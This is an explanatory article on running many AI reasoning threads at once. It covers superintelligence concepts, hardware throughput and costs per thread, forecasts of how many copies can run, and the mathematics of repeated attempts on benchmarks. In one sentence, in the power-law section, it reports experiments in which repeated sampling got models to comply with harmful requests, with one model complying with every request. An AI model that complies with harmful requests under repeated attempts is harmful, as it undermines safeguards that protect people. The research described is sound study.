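# Massively parallel AI thinking: what many simultaneous reasoning threads can achieve and what limits them

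## What parallel AI thinking is, and what is claimed for it

Parallel AI thinking means running many threads of an AI model's reasoning at the same time and using their results for a common purpose. The threads may make separate attempts at one question, work on different parts of a large project, or act as software agents that exchange messages as they work. Developers have run copies of a model side by side for years, but in 2026 they did so on a much larger scale. Some researchers and writers now claim that thousands of threads together have abilities that a single thread lacks, while others think the threads only finish the same work sooner.

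### How one model runs as many threads

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a probability for each token that might come next in a text. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A model that "thinks" before answering uses the same process to write out intermediate steps, which later steps can draw on because they are now part of the text. In the standard design, the model needs tokens 1 to 499 before it can generate token 500, so a single line of reasoning has a maximum speed that extra machines do little to raise.

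The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, tool output and the model's own reasoning must all fit inside it. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless the model has kept a summary or can read the text back from a file.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Conversations with the same model differ only in their contexts, so a computer can load one set of weights and apply it to many contexts at once. A thread is one line of reasoning with its own context. An agent is a thread that can also use tools, act over many steps and exchange messages. Threads of the same model diverge when their random draws, instructions or tool results differ.

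Extra computing power can go into reasoning in three ways, which people often confuse. One thread can think for longer. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) recounts how OpenAI made this approach prominent in 2024 with o1, a model it had trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Many threads can also work on one problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of some 10,000 simultaneous agents that reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Finally, many threads can work on many problems, as when a chatbot serves a million customers in the same hour. This shows that the company has a lot of hardware, but it isn't evidence that a million threads could solve a problem that one can't.

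### From collective superintelligence to a country of geniuses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as humans are cleverer than other animals, so it can do tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

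A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for a 2014 reading group, also distinguishes direct from indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so a collective that cannot solve a problem itself might still design a mind that can.

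Many threads of one model are a collective in Bostrom's sense, or the beginnings of one. The best-known picture of where that could lead is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting hours or weeks, and takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies. These could work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

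That definition combines all three of Bostrom's forms. Each copy is a genius on its own, so the phrase does not imply that a million ordinary minds add up to one great one. Amodei expects part of the gain to come from working on separate problems in parallel, because many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another. He also expects outside limits, such as the time that experiments take. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about risk, he repeats the definition and asks what a national security adviser should make of 50 million such geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one a human takes.

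By the autumn of 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had written in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. Understanding AI suggests that swarms of agents may follow a new "scaling law", a dependable way to turn more computing power into better results, as longer reasoning was after o1. Splitting a task among many agents gets more done in a given time, up to a point. It may also get around the limits of the context window, since each agent has to keep track of only its own part.

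Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, compared the AIs of 2025 to cavemen, isolated and without a civilisation. The implied argument is that a modern engineer's brain is much like a caveman's, and that a long history of cooperation and stored knowledge separates the two. Bostrom argued that a good part of the human advantage must lie in the individual brain, because isolated hunter-gatherer bands have skills that no other animal has, although they never belonged to a giant collective. Both can be right. Cooperation may help very little until minds reach some level of ability and a great deal after that, in which case the value of a swarm depends on how able its underlying model is.

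### The case that copies add quantity and not quality

The intuition that more thinking cannot make up for a less capable mind is older than language models. A mailing-list *FAQ* on superintelligence gives the example of a dog's brain, which would never become the equivalent of a human brain however much it was sped up. A thousand copies of the dog's brain seem no more likely to match a human one.

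The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea of a million copies of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, running on a server. Sutskever expected diminishing returns because research benefits from people who think differently, and he was unsure how much literal copies would add.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo partly agree. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents, because varied groups search more widely and take longer to settle on a wrong answer. But when a model criticises its own work, it draws on the same probabilities that produced the error, and it usually misses whatever its training data left out. They think random sampling and assigned perspectives give copies of a model some useful variety, but that models with different training data or architectures are far less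 likely to make the same errors. Their support comes from mathematical models of group search and from the history of science, and experiments would have to show how far it applies to language models.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues from experiments that more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam grants that there is less data than one would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

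Studies of human groups offer some evidence for swarms. When Michaelsen and colleagues (1989) had students take a course test alone and then retake it in groups, 215 of 222 groups beat their best member. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects similar studies, including one by Woolley and colleagues (2010), in which a group's performance was more closely related to how well its members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. But students in a class, unlike copies of a model, have learned and forgotten different things, so the classroom result fits Sutskever's point about difference at least as well as it fits the case for swarms.

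### Three readings of the claim

Some of the quarrel comes from the word "qualitatively". To say that many threads give a qualitatively new capability can mean any of the following:

1. Many threads reach the same results sooner.
2. Many threads reach results that one thread could reach only in an impractical time.
3. Many threads reach results that one thread of the same model could not reach however long it ran.

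Reading 1 is the easiest to test. An experimenter gives the same tasks to one thread and to many threads, checks that the answers are equally good, and compares the wall-clock time (the time from start to finish).

Reading 2 differs from it in degree. Suppose a job takes 10,000 hours of reasoning and divides perfectly. Ten thousand threads finish it in an hour, while one thread needs about fourteen months, which might be an acceptable wait. If the job takes a million hours, the single thread needs 114 years. Nobody will run a single thread that long for comparison, so the evidence has to be indirect. It requires a record of how much work the threads did, and tests on smaller problems to establish that a single thread keeps making progress as its time grows. Without those tests, we can't tell whether a success by many threads supports reading 2 or reading 3.

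Reading 3 requires the strictest comparison. The single thread must use the same model, the same tools and as many tokens as the whole team, and its results must have stopped improving at a level below the team's. A small experiment in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* comes close to this design. A group of specialised agents built on Llama 3.1 learned from practice problems when each should act. The group's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent on the same model. This five-point lead would support reading 3 only if the single agent had equal practice and as many tokens, and if more of either would not have closed the gap.

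There is also an argument that reading 3 cannot be true in principle. *Superintelligence 5* lists three handicaps of a collective compared with a single faster mind: it has to break the task into parts, communication between its members adds overhead, and none of its members is as fast. A comparably fast single mind should therefore do at least as well as a collective at any task. One objection is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches. The guide replies that one fast mind could take different approaches at different times.

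For language models, the argument depends on what counts as one thread. An agent with a notebook and unlimited time could play each member of a team in turn, clearing its context after each part and restarting from its notes. In principle, a team has no advantage over this agent. An agent that works in one continuous context is weaker because its window fills up and an early mistake stays in the text, where it can mislead every later step. A convincing test of reading 3 would compare the team with both kinds of single agent. If the team beats only the agent with the continuous context, its advantage comes from fresh starts, not simultaneity.

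### How a group's contributions combine

The benefit of adding members to a group depends on how the task combines their work. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified these combinations in *Group Processes and Productivity* (1972), and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies his classification to teams of language models.

| Task type | How contributions combine | Everyday example | Comparable work for AI |
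|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | One success suffices (the maximum) | One member of a quiz team knows the answer and the rest recognise it | Many attempts at a competition mathematics problem |
| Compensatory | The group averages its estimates (the mean or median) | Visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox | Forecasting the probability of an event |
| Additive | Contributions add up (the sum) | Neighbours clear snow from a street | Collecting ideas and dropping the duplicates |
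| Conjunctive | Every part must succeed (the minimum) | Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest | A chain of software changes in which each relies on the last |

Francis Galton reported in 1907 that guesses of an ox's weight at a fair were widely scattered, but their median was within 0.8 percent of the true weight. Steiner also described discretionary tasks, in which the group chooses its own rule for combining members' work. His types classify tasks by this rule rather than by subject matter, so a software project is additive when its features are independent and conjunctive when a fault in one of them breaks the whole program.

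How much extra threads help depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 openly available models in teams of up to 30. On disjunctive tasks, the chance that at least one member had the right answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points with team size, but a simple vote among members who answered directly achieved almost none of that gain. On rough numerical estimates, averaging reduced the error by only about 6 percent, because samples from one model tended to err in the same direction. The models were small, and most of them had to answer before they reasoned, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

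Steiner's types also narrow down where each reading could hold. Additive work suits reading 1, since the neighbours clear the same snow in less time. For disjunctive work, let *p* be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. If the attempts are independent and the group always recognises a correct answer, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is above zero, this approaches 1 as *N* grows, but a single thread that kept starting again would also eventually succeed, so this is reading 1 or reading 2, depending on how long that thread would take. If *p* is zero, every independent attempt fails, however many there are. Reading 3 therefore needs threads that use one another's results, so that a later attempt starts from a position that no fresh thread starts in and its *p* is above zero.

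## How many threads can run at once, and at what cost

All three readings assume that thousands of threads can run at once. In 2026 one cabinet of AI chips can run several thousand, each generating text a few times faster than a person thinks, and the largest data centres could run millions. The exact number depends on the model's size, how much text each thread keeps in its context and how fast each thread has to run.

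### From one chip to a batch of threads

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that multiply large tables of numbers. High-bandwidth memory beside each processor holds the model's weights. To generate a token, the GPU has to move weights from this memory into its arithmetic circuits. For a single thread, this transfer takes far longer than the arithmetic.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, calculates how quickly a rack of GPUs can read the weights of Kimi K2.6, a model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, lets anyone download. The model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each. An NVIDIA GB200 rack, a cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one machine, can read 576,000 GB a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

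Threads of one model share its weights, so the software batches them, reads the weights once and advances every thread in the batch by one token. Hundreds of threads then share a read that a lone thread would need to produce a single token.

Each thread also has a cost of its own. For every new token, the model looks back at all the earlier ones through sets of numbers, known as keys and values, that it computed when it first processed them. The system keeps these numbers in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache determines how much memory a thread needs:

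*M* = *n* × *L* × *d* × *b*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the context, *L* the number of layers in the model, *d* how many numbers each layer stores per token, and *b* the bytes per number. For Kimi K2.6 this comes to about 35 kilobytes per token, or 0.28 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for one of 128,000. A GB200 rack has 13,400 GB of memory, enough to hold the model's weights and about 46,000 of the short contexts or 2,900 of the long ones.

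Speed usually runs out before space does, because the rack must read every thread's cache again for each new token. Let *W* be the size of the weights, *R* the rate at which the rack reads memory, *B* the number of threads in the batch, and *c* the arithmetic time per thread per token, including a share of the time spent processing the thread's prompt. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the time *t* for one step is roughly that of the slower process:

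*t* = the larger of (*W* + *B* × *M*) / *R* and *B* × *c*

The rack produces *B* / *t* tokens a second in total, or 1 / *t* per thread. With Epoch AI's values for an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, an ideal GB200 rack would perform as follows.

| Threads in the batch | Tokens per second, each thread | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 |
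| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

Up to 869 threads, adding another slows the others little. Beyond that, the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied, and extra threads only slow the rest. The threshold falls with longer prompts, to 130 threads at 25,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the caches of about 112 threads together are as large as the whole model.

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, and estimated that the machines reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone would limit a thread to 200 tokens a second if each step produced one token. Operators avoid this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model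 checks all the guesses in a single step. This can triple generation speed but doesn't speed up prompt reading, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. After these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack with short prompts.

### One rack of current chips

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that directly measures how many coding agents a system can run at once. The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed bugs in public software, and the tester adds simultaneous agents until the system misses its speed target. The contexts range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000.

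On this test, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GPU for its GB300, the successor to the GB200, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights. A rack of 72 GPUs runs about 4,140 agents. Three quarters of requests have to reach at least 30 tokens a second, and 95 percent have to begin their answer within ten seconds. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement lists 20 tokens a second as the slowest target, so it and NVIDIA may be describing different versions of the test. OpenAI used ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. They would fill about two and a half of these racks if OpenAI's unreleased model needed as little hardware per agent as DeepSeek's, which is unlikely.

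A separate calculation with Epoch AI's formulas gives a similar number. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, its estimate for all GB200 and GB300 racks works out to 125,000 tokens a second per rack, enough for about 3,600 threads at 35 tokens a second each. The numbers agree partly by luck, because two differences shift Epoch AI's figure in opposite directions. Its calculation uses Kimi K2.6, which is smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and this raises the figure, but it also assumes that the rack processes every prompt from scratch, which lowers it.

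Agents usually reuse text that has already been processed and cached. In coding sessions that NVIDIA describes, the main agent's context averages 85,000 tokens, and 95 to 98 percent of what coding agents read is commonly in the cache. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, cached prompts make up more than 85 percent of agents' tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Threads that start from the same instructions can share one stored copy of them, so they need less memory than the same number of unrelated conversations, but they can still overload a rack. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes sessions that launch bursts of short-lived sub-agents, and long conversations that force operators to move caches to slower memory.

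On the same test, NVIDIA's older H200 runs only 1.4 agents per GPU, and the GB300 runs 41 times as many. Tuning explains some of this gap, since NVIDIA configured the GB300 and Artificial Analysis configured the H200. Memory probably explains more, because DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 GB at half a byte per weight, which leaves an eight-GPU H200 server little room for caches. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the gap is a factor of 8 on Epoch AI's index of chip performance.

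A thread's hourly cost depends on whether one counts only the tokens it writes or also those it reads. At 30 tokens a second, a thread writes 108,000 tokens an hour, which costs 43 cents at Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. But an agent reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 if the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and four fifths of the tokens it reads are charged at the cheaper cached rate. That is $12 per million output tokens, or $1.30 per thread-hour. On the same assumptions, a thread-hour of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, costs about $6.50.

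### A large data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since become the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but New Carlisle's figures still give a useful sense of scale.

A site with the same power that held only GB300s would have about 470,000 GPUs and run about 27 million threads of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This estimate uses NVIDIA's result, which amounts to 61,400 agents per megawatt of GPU power, and cautiously assumes that GPUs draw 40 percent of the site's power, while cooling, networks and other equipment draw the rest. If the site cost $35 billion, written off over five years, the building and its chips would cost about 3 cents per thread-hour.

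Customers pay a dollar or more rather than 3 cents because providers must also cover electricity, staff, idle hours and profit, and because few of them tune their systems as closely as a chip maker tunes a benchmark entry. When Epoch AI checked its index against the newer Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the output that the index predicted.

Frontier models need much more hardware per thread. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on all the AI chips that the memory produced from 2025 through 2027 allows. Their estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 1.9 billion. For the most capable models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million, which implies one to five agents per GB300. The developers don't publish the size of these models, so the estimate rests partly on what an hour of an agent's work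 costs. At these ratios, the 1.1-gigawatt site could run between 0.5 and 2.5 million frontier threads, at a building and chip cost of roughly 30 cents to $1.70 per thread-hour. The millions of copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore be about the right number for one very large data centre.

Context length limits the number of threads worldwide as much as it does in a single rack. Epoch AI calculated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens a second per thread, that is about 570 million threads with the shorter prompts and 14 million with the longer ones.

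### Few fast threads or many slow ones

An operator can run the same chips with small batches and fast threads or with large batches and slow ones. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites two measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single request on B300 chips ran at 216 tokens a second. With 64 requests at once on the slightly older B200, each ran at 40 tokens a second, for a total of 2,560. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but the larger batch produced about twelve times the total output per second, with each request running at about a fifth of the speed.

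Operators can also split the model across more GPUs so that each reads fewer weights per token, though communication between the GPUs offsets part of the speedup. According to Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like?* (2023), an operator can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. For *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so total output falls by four fifths.

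Newer hardware eases this trade-off. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack can run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, at roughly 215 tokens a second per user. It also measured up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its next rack, Vera Rubin, than from the GB300 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second. Epoch AI expects a gain of only about 2.2 times per GPU on its index, which counts how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. The 30-fold figure probably reflects how few threads a GB300 can sustain near its top speed, so it is a poor guide to the gain for an operator who wants as many threads as possible.

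NVIDIA offers a separate machine, the Groq 3 LPX, for still faster streams. Processors of this type keep the weights in memory on the chip, which is much faster to read than high-bandwidth memory but holds far less, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Artificial Analysis plans to test systems at up to 2,000 tokens a second per agent, though on gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model from OpenAI.

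For thousands of separate attempts at a problem, slow threads in large batches give the most reasoning per dollar. But a long argument in which each step depends on the previous one finishes sooner on a fast thread, and adding more slow threads doesn't help.

### Forecasts of the number of copies

In 2023, the computer scientist Steinhardt tried to predict what language models would be like in 2030. He reasoned that a company able to train a model must own enough chips to run many copies of it. He estimated that the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have run it for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed, which he put at 380 words or 500 tokens a minute. For 2030, he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, some 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the scaling rule he used, the computation needed to run a model grows only with the square root of the computation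 used to train it, so larger training runs correspond to more years of work. After correcting for GPT-3's inefficient training and an expected shortage of text, he estimated 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

If the training run took up to 1.2 years, the same chips could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at the five times human speed that Steinhardt expected. He also said that the company could raise the speed to 125 times human by accepting less total output, and could then do 360,000 years of work in three days. The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that this figure was far too high, and Steinhardt accepted the correction. Under Steinhardt's own rule for trading copies for speed, 1.8 million copies at five times human speed become 14,400 at 125 times, which would do about 14,400 years of work in three days.

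Current systems have already reached the main forecast. Five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found leading models running at between 30 and 60. The 1.1-gigawatt site could run more than Steinhardt's 300,000 copies even at the low end of the frontier estimate. Yet training runs are still much smaller than he assumed. The largest on Epoch AI's undated list, for xAI's Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a twentieth of his figure. Running that many copies became possible instead because companies bought enormous numbers of chips to serve customers, and because many current models use only a small part of their weights for each token (32 billion of a trillion in Kimi K2.6), whereas GPT-3 used all of them.

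Other forecasters also expected large numbers. *Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's guess of 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human equivalents once AI generally matches human ability. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing power. That number of copies looks attainable, but the predicted speed of 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second is three times what Kimi K3 reaches on a GB300 rack, and the forecast relied on specialised chips to achieve it.

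Estimates also diverge because people define a "worker" differently. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million. Dividing the company's computing power by the 10¹⁵ operations a second that some researchers attribute to a human brain gives only about 100,000, but that method assumes an AI needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same job. Li and Bye count hours worked, so their 33 to 171 million frontier agents, running day and night, are equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An hour of an agent's time may produce more or less useful work than an hour of a person's, and current models can't complete some jobs however many hours they run.

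### Competition for the same chips

No company can give all its chips to one swarm, because it also has to serve customers, train the next model and run the experiments that precede training. The best-known developers also don't control most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

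Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of all AI chips sold to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their raw arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because the step from the H200's generation to the GB300's was unusually large. Demand may be growing faster than supply. Token traffic rose about tenfold in a year at Google and, by one estimate, across all providers, and Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at busy hours.

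The price of a fixed level of ability is falling fast. Emberson and Roodman, in a study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimate that it has dropped about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The price of the best models has not fallen like this. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens in the spring of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 in September, or $5.40 for an hour of continuous writing at 30 tokens a second. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that, at Astra's price, the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes and the other problems they attempted would cost $15 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 million every three and a quarter hours.

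## What repeated independent attempts gain

The simplest way to use several thousand threads is to give them all the same problem, keep them from communicating, and stop when one of them solves it. Nobody has to divide the task or merge partial results. How much time this saves depends on how rarely an attempt succeeds.

### The coverage formula

As before, *p* is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. The chance that all *N* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Researchers call the chance of at least one success "coverage" or "pass@*N*", and also use both terms for its average over a set of problems. Attempts are independent if the random draws in one thread don't affect those in another. They still have the same *p*, because every thread uses the same model on the same problem.

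| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 63 percent recurs because, when *N* equals 1/*p*, the chance that every attempt fails is about 1/*e*, or 37 percent. Three times as many attempts raise coverage to 95 percent. When *N* is far below 1/*p*, coverage is roughly *N* × *p*, so doubling the threads roughly doubles coverage, but it remains small. At about $6.50 for an hour of Claude Opus 4.7's work as an agent, 10,000 hour-long attempts would cost about $65,000, and a million would cost about $6.5 million.

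Using coverage to measure performance also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that without a checker, extra attempts stop improving the chosen answer early, even though they keep increasing coverage.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many more problems models could solve with repeated attempts than with the single attempt most users gave them at the time. On four of their five problem sets, which covered mathematics and programming, they drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from small open models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real bug reports from public software projects. They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on this set because each attempt is a whole session of reading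 and editing code.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used two stronger models, fixed 43 percent. Weaker models gained more in relative terms. Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH, a set of school competition problems. But the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen too little code in training.

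Repetition was also sometimes cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39. For the same amount of arithmetic, an 8-billion-weight Llama model covered more of the mathematics problems than the 70-billion-weight version, but the larger model almost always covered more of the competitive programming problems.

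### Why average coverage rises slowly

An average success rate is a poor guide to what repetition will gain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in that study, solves a MATH problem on 27 percent of attempts on average. Using the solve rates measured for each problem, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) finds that ten attempts would cover 61 percent of the problems. If every problem had a *p* of 0.27, ten attempts would cover 1 − 0.73^10 of them, or 96 percent. The measured rates give a lower figure because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and on the easy ones most of the ten attempts are superfluous.

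The same unevenness explains why failures fall far more slowly across many problems than on any single one, a puzzle that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) took up in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On a single problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − *p*, so it shrinks exponentially. The average over many problems follows something close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by about the same factor.

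The reason is that the distribution of difficulty has a long tail near zero. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Suppose that, for small *p*, the density of problems with success rate *p* is *c* *p*^(*α* − 1), where *c* and *α* are positive constants. A smaller *α* means that more of the hard problems crowd towards zero. The average failure rate after *N* attempts is then

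*F*(*N*) = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* × *c* *p*^(*α* − 1) d*p*

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*N* is close to *e*^(−*pN*). Now substitute *z* = *pN*, so that *p* = *z*/*N* and d*p* = d*z*/*N*. All the powers of *N* come out of the integral:

*F*(*N*) ≈ *c* *N*^(−*α*) ∫ *e*^(−*z*) *z*^(*α* − 1) d*z* = *c* Γ(*α*) *N*^(−*α*)

The integral now runs from zero to infinity and equals the gamma function Γ(*α*), which is constant for a given *α*. Informally, *N* attempts solve nearly all the problems with *p* well above 1/*N* and few of those with *p* well below it. The remaining failures are roughly the problems with *p* below 1/*N*, whose share shrinks as *N*^(−*α*).

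In Brown and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The hundredfold increase in attempts cut the number of unsolved problems by a factor of 11, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in the average requires a power-law tail of hard problems. An exception supports this explanation. In experiments with repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, one model complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of resistant requests, and its average fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the distribution of solve rates to forecast coverage at large *N*, which on synthetic data needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the average curve.

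The tail also matters when there are many problems and a limited number of attempts. If the operator repeats each problem until a thread solves it before moving on to the next, a nearly impossible problem will eventually use up the rest of the budget. In Meir and colleagues' model, when *α* is below 1, the more common case for language models, the mean number of attempts per problem is infinite and the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power *α*.

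The Reset-and-Discard method tries every open problem once, drops the solved ones, and repeats. Provably, no other way of allocating independent attempts does better, because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. The number solved grows in proportion to the budget as long as fresh problems remain. But the proof counts all problems as equally valuable, and someone who wants one particular theorem has to keep trying to prove it.

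### Frontier models in 2026

Stronger models have uneven solve rates too. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers, and a contractor asked three leading models each question 20 times.

| Model | Correct attempts | Questions solved at least once | Solved in 1 to 4 of 20 attempts | Solved in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
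| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 | 12 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 | 20 | 1 |

If all the questions had been equally hard for Claude Opus 4.7, 20 attempts would have solved about 96 of them instead of 44. Gemini was right more often per attempt but solved fewer questions overall, so the model with the best average isn't always the best one to run repeatedly. Some failures are weak evidence about mathematical ability, since Gemini gave no answer in 58 percent of its attempts and Claude in 35 percent.

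Moving to a new generation of models raised scores more than giving older models 20 attempts. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the questions with one attempt at each, with web search and code execution enabled. *CurveShift* (2026) found a similar gap on hard test items. Older models solved 3.8 percent per attempt and 7 percent within ten attempts, while newer ones solved 27.6 percent in one. Repetition still had some value, since weaker models given 20 attempts in May had solved two of the four Leipzig questions that all the September models missed.

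Open problems are a harder test because no model can have seen a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two.

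Adamczewski and Bloom then ran further attempts, many with larger budgets, which raised the number of resolved conjectures to five. The model succeeded on one conjecture in six of six attempts and on another in four of four. It disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931 in two of four attempts, and it proved two others in one of three attempts each. All 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The total cost rose from roughly $20,000 after the first round to over $220,000, about eleven times as much for two and a half times as many results.

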